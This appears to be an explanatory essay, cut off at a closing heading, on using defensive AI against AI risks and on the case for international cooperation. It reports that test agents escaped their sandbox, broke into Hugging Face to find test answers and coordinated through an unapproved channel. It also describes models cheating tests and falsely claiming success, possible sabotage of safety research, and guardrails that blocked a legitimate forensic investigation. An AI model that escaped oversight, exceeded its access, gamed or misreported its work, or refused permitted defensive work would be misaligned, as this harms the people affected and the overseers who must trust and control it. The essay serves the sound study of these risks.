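# Using AI to counter the risks of AI, and the case for doing it with other countries

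## What the proposal says

Companies increasingly use AI to guard against harm from AI. They run AI tools that detect intrusions into computer networks, look for software flaws before attackers find them, and monitor other AI systems. Supporters of a related policy proposal argue that people now need AI to detect and limit the harm that AI does, that this harm crosses borders as the harm of climate change does, and that countries should therefore build their defences together before a catastrophe. Many people accept the claim about technology but not the one about diplomacy, or the reverse.

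A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions on computers with little human direction. Given a goal, it might write programs, search the web and hand parts of the job to other agents. *Defensive AI* is AI that people use to find, prevent, limit or repair harm, including harm done by or with other AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines defensive technologies as those that reduce the risk from another technology without modifying it. This definition includes software that monitors a dangerous model, but not retraining the model to behave better.

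*Resilience* is a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm that prevention did not stop. Much of it involves no AI, such as the two-step logins and offline backups that Bengio and colleagues list among measures against cyberattacks. The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more in a given field, for the same effort. A tool that finds software flaws helps whoever holds it, so the balance depends on who gets the tool first and how fast the other side can react. The balance may also differ between software and disease. *Transboundary harm* is serious harm in one country caused by activity in another.

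### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AI acts too fast, and on too large a scale, for people alone to watch it and respond.
2. The harm that AI does crosses borders.
3. Defences that one country builds for itself leave gaps.
4. Countries take a long time to reach agreement, so an agreement that waits for a disaster may come too late.

Conclusion: countries should build defensive AI, build it jointly, and start before a catastrophe.

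Only premise 1 supports defensive AI, and it has nothing to do with other countries. Technology executives already argue for this half of the proposal by itself, without calling for partnership between states. *The future is AI vs. AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports a broad view among executives and security researchers that AI should help write the rules for other AI, investigate agents that misbehave and stop them, because attacks now outrun all-human teams. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an interviewer that everyone needs to hope the problem is one of engineering, since otherwise nobody can solve it. Huang was announcing a platform for monitoring and quarantining agents at the time, and Nvidia gains if the view spreads, because security agents need computing power too. His commercial interest is a reason to examine the claim closely, but it doesn't refute it.

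Premise 1 also does not justify defensive AI without a further assumption, that the defensive tools work well enough and do not help attackers just as much. If people cannot keep up with AI, they could instead slow down or restrict the AI they have to watch.

The case for partnership rests on premises 2 and 3, which are easy to confuse. National defences can be enough even when harm crosses borders. A hospital that keeps its software up to date is protected against a known flaw wherever the attacker is. Premise 3 holds where a country's safety depends on what happens elsewhere, such as whether a foreign laboratory tests its models or a foreign government passes on a warning. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls this a "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. A gap in one country's regulation can become a risk for every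 country, and the world lacks a joint mechanism that could quickly halt a dangerous system.

That argument concerns rules and emergency procedures, however, and one could act on all of it without building any defensive tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes partnership of roughly this kind, through shared testing methods, technical standards, incident reports and exchange of information. It adds that any joint scheme, with or without defensive AI, has to cover the actors and activities that create the hazard, because careful countries gain little from an agreement if the danger comes from a country outside it.

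Premise 4, which is about timing, can be a reason to act sooner on either half of the proposal, but acting early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed, while governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work. Early action therefore looks best for defences that would be useful in many different futures, and worst for an elaborate institution designed around one guess about what the disaster will be.

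### Three sources of risk

The right defence depends on where the harm starts. *Misuse* is when people intentionally use AI to cause harm, such as fraud, break-ins or making a weapon. In the second kind of case, the AI itself acts against its instructions, or against what the people who gave them plainly meant. The third kind comes from *failures that spread through connected systems*, which can happen without any single part doing anything very dramatic. Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can pass between interacting agents and grow as they spread. Their clearest example of the general pattern doesn't involve AI. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

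A company can fight misuse by checking who its customers are and by training its models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals help much less when an agent goes wrong during a legitimate job, because there is no ill-intentioned customer to refuse. The usual tool for that problem is an *AI monitor*, an AI system that reads the inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity of another AI and flags what looks harmful. The most important defenses against spreading failures are still the old ones: separating networks, keeping spare capacity, and being able to shut one part down without losing the rest.

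Real incidents do not always stay inside these boxes, as the best-documented one of 2026 shows.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had made them less likely to refuse such work for the test. The test environment was supposed to have no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents found a way out of it and then into Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers to the test.

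The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), whom OpenAI let investigate on its premises, established that the agents coordinated through a channel nobody at OpenAI had approved. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

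Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company noticed the intrusion with the help of language models, which sort through its security alerts. Several alerts together revealed the attack. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial frontier models run by other companies. These were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The models' *guardrails*, the safeguards that block dangerous requests, stopped the work because a request to analyse real attack code looks much the same whether it comes from an investigator or an attacker.

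So Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, had released it only in mid-June, according to Fortune (2026). The staff used it to finish in hours an analysis that they say would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the passwords in it, never left the company's computers. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

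The incident had features of more than one of the three sources of risk. Most headlines called the agents "rogue", which would put the case under AI that acts against its instructions. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejects the word because the agent did what it was asked to do, though by cheating. These views are closer than they sound. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, and by breaking into another company they followed the literal task but defeated its purpose. The incident also had some features of a spreading failure, because the agents used accounts on other companies' services along the way. At first, Hugging Face could not rule out misuse either. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it still did not know which model had attacked it or who was behind the attack. OpenAI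 named its own models five days later. A defender may therefore have to act during an incident without knowing which kind of risk it is facing.

The case is good but incomplete evidence for premise 1. AI shortened the job of reading seventeen thousand machine actions. But the comparison is Hugging Face's own estimate, and the difference is between hours and days, so people working alone could still have done the job more slowly. Events inside OpenAI fit the premise less well. A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, twelve days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Staff on duty investigated and decided that the test did not need to stop. Axios reports that some weeks earlier an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to. Although the machines acted fast, staff had time to halt the test. They lacked a rule for doing so when the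 warning came, or perhaps the inclination, and more defensive AI would not obviously have supplied either.

The breach supports premise 2 only indirectly. The recorded harm passed between two companies headquartered in the United States, so it doesn't demonstrate transboundary harm, although the same agents could plausibly have reached a company in another country over the internet. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

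The Chinese model, the detail people most often cite in favour of partnership, supports premise 3 less well than it first appears. A foreign tool did fill a gap that American tools had left, but no government arranged this. Hugging Face downloaded a model that Z.ai had already released publicly. OpenAI soon admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models, which closes much of the gap without foreign help. One can read the episode as a case for open-weight models, or for better access rules at American companies, at least as easily as for a treaty. It is not evidence for or against premise 4, since no states had to agree on anything.

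### Bengio's proposal of 2023

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of modern machine learning, joined both halves of the argument well before the breach, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*. Bengio was concerned about "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not any person wants them to. He argued that regulation would reduce the danger, but some countries would have weak rules, some firms and armies would cut corners, and the rules might arrive too late. Humanity therefore needed a "Plan B" of defensive AIs that could counter the rogue ones, alongside regulation and safety research. His reason had more to do with intelligence than speed, since it makes sense for people facing an opponent smarter than they are to have help that is also smarter.

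The essay proposes a network of research laboratories in several democracies, with the single mission of defending humanity against rogue AI. The laboratories would be non-profit, mostly publicly funded but independent of governments, and their rules would forbid them to use their work for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power. It would also work with a body that represents all countries, including undemocratic ones, and be linked to an institution such as the United Nations. The laboratories would share their progress with one another but keep their defensive methods secret from everyone else, so that attackers could not design around them. Some safety methods would be shared with all countries.

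Computer viruses cross borders, so several governments may have to act for a defence to work. This part of the case for involving many countries restates premise 2. The more important part is not among the four premises. Bengio feared what would happen if one country or company held the most advanced AI and then fell under bad leadership or lost control of its system. If several laboratories were at a similar level, a rogue AI from one would face defensive AIs from the others that were at least as capable.

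That last step depends on the offence-defence balance, because equal ability is enough only if defending is not much harder than attacking. If one successful attack can do irreparable damage and the defenders have to stop every attempt, several good AIs may still lose to one bad one. The network would also have spread advanced AI among more laboratories, creating more places where something could go wrong. Its secrecy is another difficulty. Hugging Face could defend itself in 2026 because a Chinese company had published its model, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety "will be solved in the open". Bengio's network would have kept its best defences closed and had no member in China.

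Bengio recognised that a defensive AI might itself go rogue, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to build one guaranteed not to. By 2025 this problem had become the centre of his work. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could serve as a monitor and guardrail for agents that do pursue goals.

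## The case for building defensive AI

Bengio's plan for a network of laboratories drew on an older idea, that people who cannot stop a dangerous technology may still be able to get the protection against it first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called this *differential technological development*. Bostrom thought that people can influence how fast particular technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He wanted them to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered this as an alternative to slowing all technology, because technology can lower risk as well as raise it.

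Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, took up a similar idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) presented it as a reply to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto had called for faster technological progress. Buterin agreed that most technologies leave people better off, but he thought advanced AI was unusually likely to be an exception. He proposed *defensive accelerationism*, or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that protect people. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic", because Buterin distrusts protection that depends on one powerful authority. This would give him reason to object to Bengio's network, which would have kept its best methods secret.

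Bostrom advised slowing some technologies and speeding up others, but most recent proposals for defensive AI concentrate on speeding up. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a practical reason for this in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). One organisation can often speed up a helpful tool by itself, whereas delaying a harmful technology may require many others to agree. Much of the appeal of defensive AI is that work on it can begin without a treaty.

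### Two feedback loops

The most detailed version of the argument comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic and writes on this subject in a personal capacity. He focuses on the *alignment problem*, which is how to build very capable AI that does not seek power against people's wishes.

As AI does more of the work of AI research, each generation of models helps to build the next one faster. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith calls this the AI capabilities feedback loop. He worries that if safety work still depends on human researchers, who are few and slow, the models may soon become too capable for anyone to control. He therefore wants a second loop, in which people use the models they can already trust to get better at handling more capable ones, and then use those models in the same way. This safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or help people restrain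 it.

The safety loop works by strengthening three things, which Carlsmith calls security factors:

- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. AI could do alignment research, and it could also make the rest of the world harder to attack, for instance by securing software, watching for rogue AI activity and speeding up the development of vaccines.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a particular development is. AI could design and run tests of other models, or make forecasts that people can later score against events.
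- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer AI development or hold it back. AI could help rivals find a deal that suits them both, or help engineers design chips that report how their owners are using them.

The list includes restraint, so defensive AI can also be useful to someone who wants a pause in AI development. But calling restraint "defensive" goes well beyond the usual meaning of the word. Carlsmith's examples of restraint include cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects and, at the extreme, military enforcement, which he considers an unusually dangerous use of AI.

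The timing matters because the AI has to be good enough to help but still too weak to take over. Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the period when frontier models could radically improve the three security factors but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. His rough plan is to reach this period, stay in it as long as possible, learn how to get useful safety work out of the models, and then do a great deal of that work. If companies and governments will slow down only for a limited time, there is a case for doing so during the sweet spot. An earlier pause would mostly give human researchers more time, and a later one would leave people working with systems that could already overpower them.

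Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is decisive. An early pause might make later ones easier, because governments would have had practice and built some of the machinery. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race towards danger and stop at the last moment. There may be no sweet spot, if AI becomes dangerous as soon as it becomes really useful, or the capabilities loop may move everyone through the sweet spot too quickly for it to matter.

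The sweet spot also depends partly on precautions, which developers can misjudge. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI misjudged how well its test environment could contain its agents. Those agents were nowhere near disempowering humanity, but the same kind of mistake with a much more capable model could take people out of the sweet spot without their noticing.

### Getting the useful tools first

Forethought covers a wider range of tools than Carlsmith, who cares mainly about alignment. Forethought is concerned with *existential risk*, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and groups the tools by what they would help people do.

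*Epistemic* tools would help people see what is coming and decide how to respond. Examples are AI forecasters, fact-checkers, and assistants that help leaders avoid a catastrophic decision in a fast-moving crisis. *Coordination* tools would help groups reach agreements and keep them, for example by negotiating on their behalf or inspecting a site without leaking its secrets. *Risk-targeted* tools would each deal with a particular danger. They include automated safety research, stronger information security, and systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from ordering the parts of a pandemic virus.

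Companies will build many of these tools anyway, but Forethought argues that speeding them up can still help, because even a small change in timing can change which of two events happens first. Suppose attackers will be able to use AI to break into a common type of industrial controller in June, and defenders will get an AI tool that repairs the flaw in August. Bringing the repair tool forward by three months, to May, would let the defenders act first.

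Forethought finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades. Deliberate effort may bring the most obviously profitable tools forward by only weeks or a few months, because investors are already paying for them. Tools that are harder to imagine, or that few customers would buy, may come many months or even years sooner. Someone who wants to speed up a tool of this kind can collect training data for the task, create a test that lets developers measure progress, or persuade an AI company to set aside computing power. Sometimes the technology is ready but institutions don't trust it or can't easily use it, and then improving the interface may help more than improving the model.

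Forethought thinks that around 30 percent of the people working on existential risk should already focus on building defensive AI. This is a judgement about priorities, and Forethought doesn't measure how much sooner any tool has arrived because of such work. It also warns that coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it. A tool that lets people make binding commitments would also let them make binding threats.

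### Adapting to AI that anyone can get

The falling price of AI is a separate argument for building defensive AI. In 2020, the computing power needed to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

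*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses these figures to argue that control over who has a capability weakens as the capability gets cheaper. A government can supervise a few large companies, but not every small group that could train a dangerous model, and trying to do so would be undesirable. Safeguards inside the models don't solve the problem, because some developers leave them out and small teams can cheaply remove them from any model they can download. Safeguards also block useful work, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less helpful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

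Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability while taking as given that certain people have it. They describe three stages, in which someone uses AI dangerously, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can try to avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the wider damage.

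One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Governments can make such attacks less likely by agreeing to track down and prosecute the people behind them. An attack is less likely to succeed if the grid's operators have used AI to find and fix flaws in their software and have shared warnings with each other. If the power does go out, fewer people will die where hospitals have backup generators and engineers have practised restarting the grid.

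Societies will have to keep updating these measures because the models keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of identifying and assessing the risks, working out possible responses, putting the best ones in place, and measuring the results before starting again. For the power grid, this might mean testing what a new model can do to industrial software before its release, comparing the cost of faster repairs with the cost of spare generators, and then running a drill to measure how long the power stays out. The cycle can be very slow. AI is changing much faster than cigarettes did, and societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

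Most of the measures in the power grid example need no AI, so falling prices are mainly an argument for resilience. The case for defensive AI also depends on the models anyone can get being weaker than the frontier models. If so, defenders with early access to a frontier model can repair the flaws it finds before an equally strong model reaches everyone else. This works only if the lag is long enough for people to install the repairs and the companies let defenders use their best models. The second condition was not met for Hugging Face in July 2026, and it had to fall back on a model that any attacker could also have downloaded.

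### The versions for governments and companies

In *To defend against malicious AI*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Nouri (2025) applies the idea to United States policy. American policy at the time relied on keeping advanced chips away from rivals and encouraging companies to build safeguards into their models. Nouri thought both measures were becoming less effective, since China was building its own chips and capable open models were spreading. The essay therefore calls for a third pillar, a "digital immune system" of AI that detects and responds to attacks.

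Developers would train such a system on records of normal activity and known attacks. It would run inside the equipment it protects, flag departures from normal activity, and act to contain them, perhaps before anyone noticed. Banks already stop fraudulent payments in roughly this way. Nouri would extend the method to electricity substations, where a model could detect an unusual change in voltage before it damages the equipment, and to laboratories that make DNA to order.

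Defensive AI can harm what it protects, just as real immune systems sometimes attack the body. A model that shut down a substation because of an unusual but harmless reading would cause the outage its owners wanted to prevent. What counts as normal will also keep changing as companies give more of their ordinary work to AI agents. Much therefore depends on the less exciting parts of Nouri's programme, which include independent testing of the tools, help for small utilities and schools with few technical staff, and protection of the defensive systems against tampering.

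In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and their colleagues are more concerned with attacks that nobody has seen yet. They want the United States and its allies to find out what the worst people in the world could do with the most advanced models. They compare this work to vaccine design, for which scientists often have to handle the dangerous pathogen. Countermeasures to dangerous AI will probably involve advanced AI too, and somebody will have to deliberately build harmful models to learn how to stop them.

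Zelikow and colleagues doubt that companies would do this work on their own, because it is unlikely to be profitable and companies lack secret intelligence about what enemies are attempting. Governments lack the staff and the computing power. They therefore propose a partnership between the two, which they call a "base camp", to evaluate the worst dangers and prepare countermeasures. The proposal leaves open whether governments should also push for AI that exceeds human abilities in every area.

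The partnership would grow out of cooperation between the American and British AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, the government bodies that test frontier models. Only a small circle of allies would do the sensitive work. A larger group of countries that supply chips and other equipment could agree on common safeguards, and China would be welcome in that group if it set up its own institute.

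A model built to do harm might be stolen or get out of control. Zelikow and colleagues call such models a "fraught, humbling, and morally challenging necessity", and want governments to regulate work on them as strictly as research on the most dangerous germs. Whether that is enough depends on good security, which Zelikow and colleagues say companies probably can't achieve without substantial government help.

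In September 2026, technology executives told Bomey and Sabin that AI should police AI. News had just come out that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents, when the public had known of only dozens. One executive compared writing rules for AI agents to keeping a teenager at home at night. A parent can forbid leaving by the doors and windows, but would never think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. The hope is that AI can identify more of these escape routes than people can.

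Like Nvidia, other companies have a commercial interest in defensive AI. Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike have introduced AI models for cybersecurity, and Palo Alto Networks sells a service that uses frontier models to find flaws and recommend repairs. Google also builds frontier models, so it profits from both the technology that creates the problem and the defence against it. Bernardi and colleagues, who work at universities and a policy institute, reached a similar view, so the case for defensive AI is more than a sales pitch. But the companies' need for customers does affect which defences they will build.

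### Would it be enough?

These arguments make it very plausible that safety work will need AI. It doesn't follow that AI will be enough to make people safe, or that anyone will use enough of it for defence.

The market will pay for some kinds of defence. Banks, for example, will buy network protection because they lose money when criminals break in. But no company loses a sale because it did too little testing on a model that might escape human control in three years. Nouri observes that far more money goes into making models capable than making them safe, and Zelikow and colleagues expect the same gap in their own field. Carlsmith adds that AI may learn to speed up capabilities research well before it can do much for safety, which may leave too little time for safety work. He admits in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that he has no clever reply to these worries. People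 will have to provide the money, staff, computing power and time.

He says more about three objections that would apply even if money were plentiful. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad. Power-seeking AI may secretly sabotage safety work in particular, because its success would work against the AI's goals. And any AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over, so people would have to solve the alignment problem before they could use it.

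Carlsmith separates research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof from research that they can judge only by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about handing the first kind to AI, which could then very quickly produce better ways of checking the second. For example, researchers could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder problems that they can still mark, and use the results to estimate how far to trust it on problems that nobody can mark.

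On sabotage, he thinks the first models able to do expert alignment research may have no hidden plans, and that researchers may be able to catch those that do. As a last resort, people could use untrustworthy models for work they can check very thoroughly, while closing off the models' opportunities to do damage. He also answers the third objection with this last resort and the sweet spot, but he writes that the prospect "should scare us" and that people should look for another plan first.

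In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming. The breach of July 2026 does not settle whether that has changed, because agents that break into a company to cheat on a test are not necessarily pursuing a long-term plan of their own. However, they did find a way to coordinate without approval, so closing off their opportunities is harder than it sounds.

A team at the UK's AI Security Institute has since challenged the more optimistic part of the argument. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if the AIs doing the research sabotage nothing, they could produce a convincing but badly mistaken report that the next model is safe. Nobody can test that conclusion directly, because doing so would mean giving a powerful model a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have to rely on indirect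 evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it shows as a whole.

AI makes this judgement harder. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same assumption and are wrong only if it is false, the chance is still 20 percent. Someone who wrongly treats the errors as independent will be far too confident, even if each study's 20 percent estimate is correct.

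Bowkis and colleagues point to errors that models already make. Given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but errors on harder tasks may be more difficult to spot, and there may be no second chance to correct them. Physicists believed for decades that an invisible medium carried light, and later experiments corrected them without much harm. A mistaken safety report, however, could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the error. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* made the related point that researchers trying to make AI more capable can always fail and try again.

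Like Carlsmith, his critics Bowkis and colleagues regard learning from easier tasks as one of the two leading ways forward. The other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check. The two sides disagree about whether a large amount of checkable research can make the part that can't be checked trustworthy, and neither has yet shown that it can or can't.

The objection has much less force outside alignment research. As Carlsmith notes, people can evaluate work on cybersecurity or forecasting more easily, since a forecast comes true or doesn't, and an engineer can attack a repaired program to see whether it holds. People are also more likely to survive and correct a mistake in these fields. The case for defensive AI is therefore strongest for tools in fields like these, and weakest where AI would have to certify that a more powerful AI is safe. AI monitors fall in between, because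 people can test them on known kinds of bad behaviour but not on kinds nobody has imagined.

Carlsmith also considers several side effects. Companies might use the promise of AI safety work as cover for building dangerous models. He accepts that this could happen, but sees it as a reason to resist the misuse rather than give up the work. Safety projects might also speed up AI in general, though he thinks their contribution would be small compared with the huge sums companies already spend on that. Finally, people might come to depend on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own defences. He worries about this "a bit", but expects the benefits to outweigh it if the AI behaves as intended. His answer depends mostly on that condition, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt anyone could confirm it.

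Even if everything goes well, defensive AI needs time to work. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the length of each stage of AI development will still matter when AI does most or all of the alignment research. A company that is ahead of its competitors can get some of that time by itself, but only as much as its lead allows.

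## The case for acting with other countries

A government that wants more time for safety work has much the same problem as a leading company. It can slow its own laboratories, but laboratories elsewhere will carry on, and people can use their models almost anywhere. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, made a version of this argument in September 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his view that a government's first responsibility is to protect its own citizens, including from AI, but that global coordination is also indispensable because neither AI nor its risks stop at borders. Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, uneven and impossible to verify.

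Nearly everyone who argues for partnership starts from borders. But harm crosses them in several ways, which call for different kinds of cooperation.

### How the harm crosses borders

Models cross borders when people copy them or use them over the internet. Hugging Face got GLM-5.2 from a company in Beijing by downloading it, and a criminal in another country could have done the same. Once someone has a copy, neither the developer nor its government can take it back. A closed model, which stays on its developer's computers, is easier to control because the developer can block a customer who misuses it. But people also use closed models developed in other countries, and their own governments may have little say over the safeguards.

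AI agents can do damage abroad without anyone copying a model. Suppose an agent run by a company in one country breaks into a bank in another, working through a rented server in a third. The bank's government may need help from the other two countries to find out who is responsible and stop the attack. Identifying the attacker can be hard even within one country. When Hugging Face disclosed the July breach, it did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's, though both companies are American.

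Flaws in software can cause harm across borders because many countries run the same programs. If an AI finds a flaw in a program that a Norwegian bank and a Kenyan hospital both use, an attacker can use it against both at once. One good team could also fix the program for every country, which makes the repair a *public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Each country is then tempted to leave the cost to others, and the work may not get done even though all would gain. Governments therefore have a good reason to share the cost of some defences, whatever they think about rogue AI.

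Pathogens can spread between countries without a network, so a country can screen every order for synthetic DNA on its own territory and still suffer an epidemic that began with an unscreened order elsewhere. Someone can also make a false video in one country about an election in another, and the voters who see it may never learn where it came from. Guterres told the UN Security Council in November that AI-driven falsehoods had already fuelled polarisation and undermined trust in political processes, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was especially worried about peace talks, because parties who cannot agree on what is real will struggle to agree on anything else.

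Computer viruses, epidemics and propaganda crossed borders long before AI, so premise 2 is easy to accept when people misuse AI. There is less evidence for it when AI agents attack without being told to, since the Hugging Face breach involved two American companies.

### Where national defences fall short

The people who could prevent a harm often live in a different country from the people who suffer it. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said in November that developers in a couple of places may build the models, but the risk can travel anywhere. He added that many countries cannot test models from abroad or prepare properly for a cyberattack. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

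allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes an interview with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, at the summit her country hosted with the UN that month. The interviewer asked whether a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and wanted the right to cut off access to be a condition of the sale.

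A switch of this kind would help if the danger came from a model that Barbadian banks were using themselves. It would not stop an agent attacking from abroad, because the agent could still reach Barbadian systems after Barbados had cut off its own access to the model. Barbados would need the developer or the developer's government to stop such an attack. It might also have trouble getting the switch, since a developer can afford to lose so small a market. The developer would find it much harder to refuse fifty countries making the same demand.

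Countries also depend on each other for warnings. Guterres wants governments and companies to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that countries can learn from each other, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Near misses are particularly easy to keep quiet because they have no victims to complain. The episode at OpenAI was still a near miss when the company's monitoring tool raised its alert in June. A warning to other companies might have led Hugging Face to look more closely at its own systems, though it is impossible to know.

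Countries also compete for AI companies. If one country requires six months of testing before a model's release and another requires none, companies have a reason to move to the second country or release their models there first. Governments that fear losing an industry may weaken their rules. Guterres calls this a "race to the bottom on AI safety". Common rules would remove the advantage of skipping the tests, but only if the countries where companies build frontier models adopt them.

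### What the advocates want

Guterres made his main proposal on 23 November 2026, at the end of the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados. He asked UN member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by credible and independent oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help putting these into practice.

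Gill had said three days earlier of the planned document, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own national arrangements for AI safety. This makes it easier to accept, but Guterres himself had complained about voluntary pauses. In September he had said that slowing AI down would take "more than good intentions". A framework that countries may use as they like also depends on good intentions, unless the independent overseers get access to the laboratories and some way to act on what they find.

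Speaking to the Security Council the day after the summit, Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because somebody holds the makers to account. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, but nothing in Gill's description would let anyone withdraw an AI model. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to see the proposal through.

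The UN already has two bodies to build on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on risks and opportunities, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where the panel presents its report (UN News, 2025). Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. The panel presented a preliminary report there and warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with what AI can do (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). These bodies give countries common evidence and a place to talk, but neither carries out inspections.

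Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, look to older institutions for a model. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

Robinson also belongs to The Elders, a group of independent world leaders that has asked for something firmer than Gill's framework. The group rejects "uncoordinated national responses" and wants a new global system modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty legally binds most states not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the agency sends inspectors to check. Inspection would be harder for AI, because copies of a model are much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment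 plant. The Elders also want the idea of AI safety to include social, political and economic effects, which would give more countries a reason to take part but also more to disagree about.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, have taken a position between those of Gill and The Elders. They want governments to consider a new international institution but have not proposed a treaty to create it. Their statement was the first of three international texts on AI safety in the autumn of 2026.

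### The Call for Control

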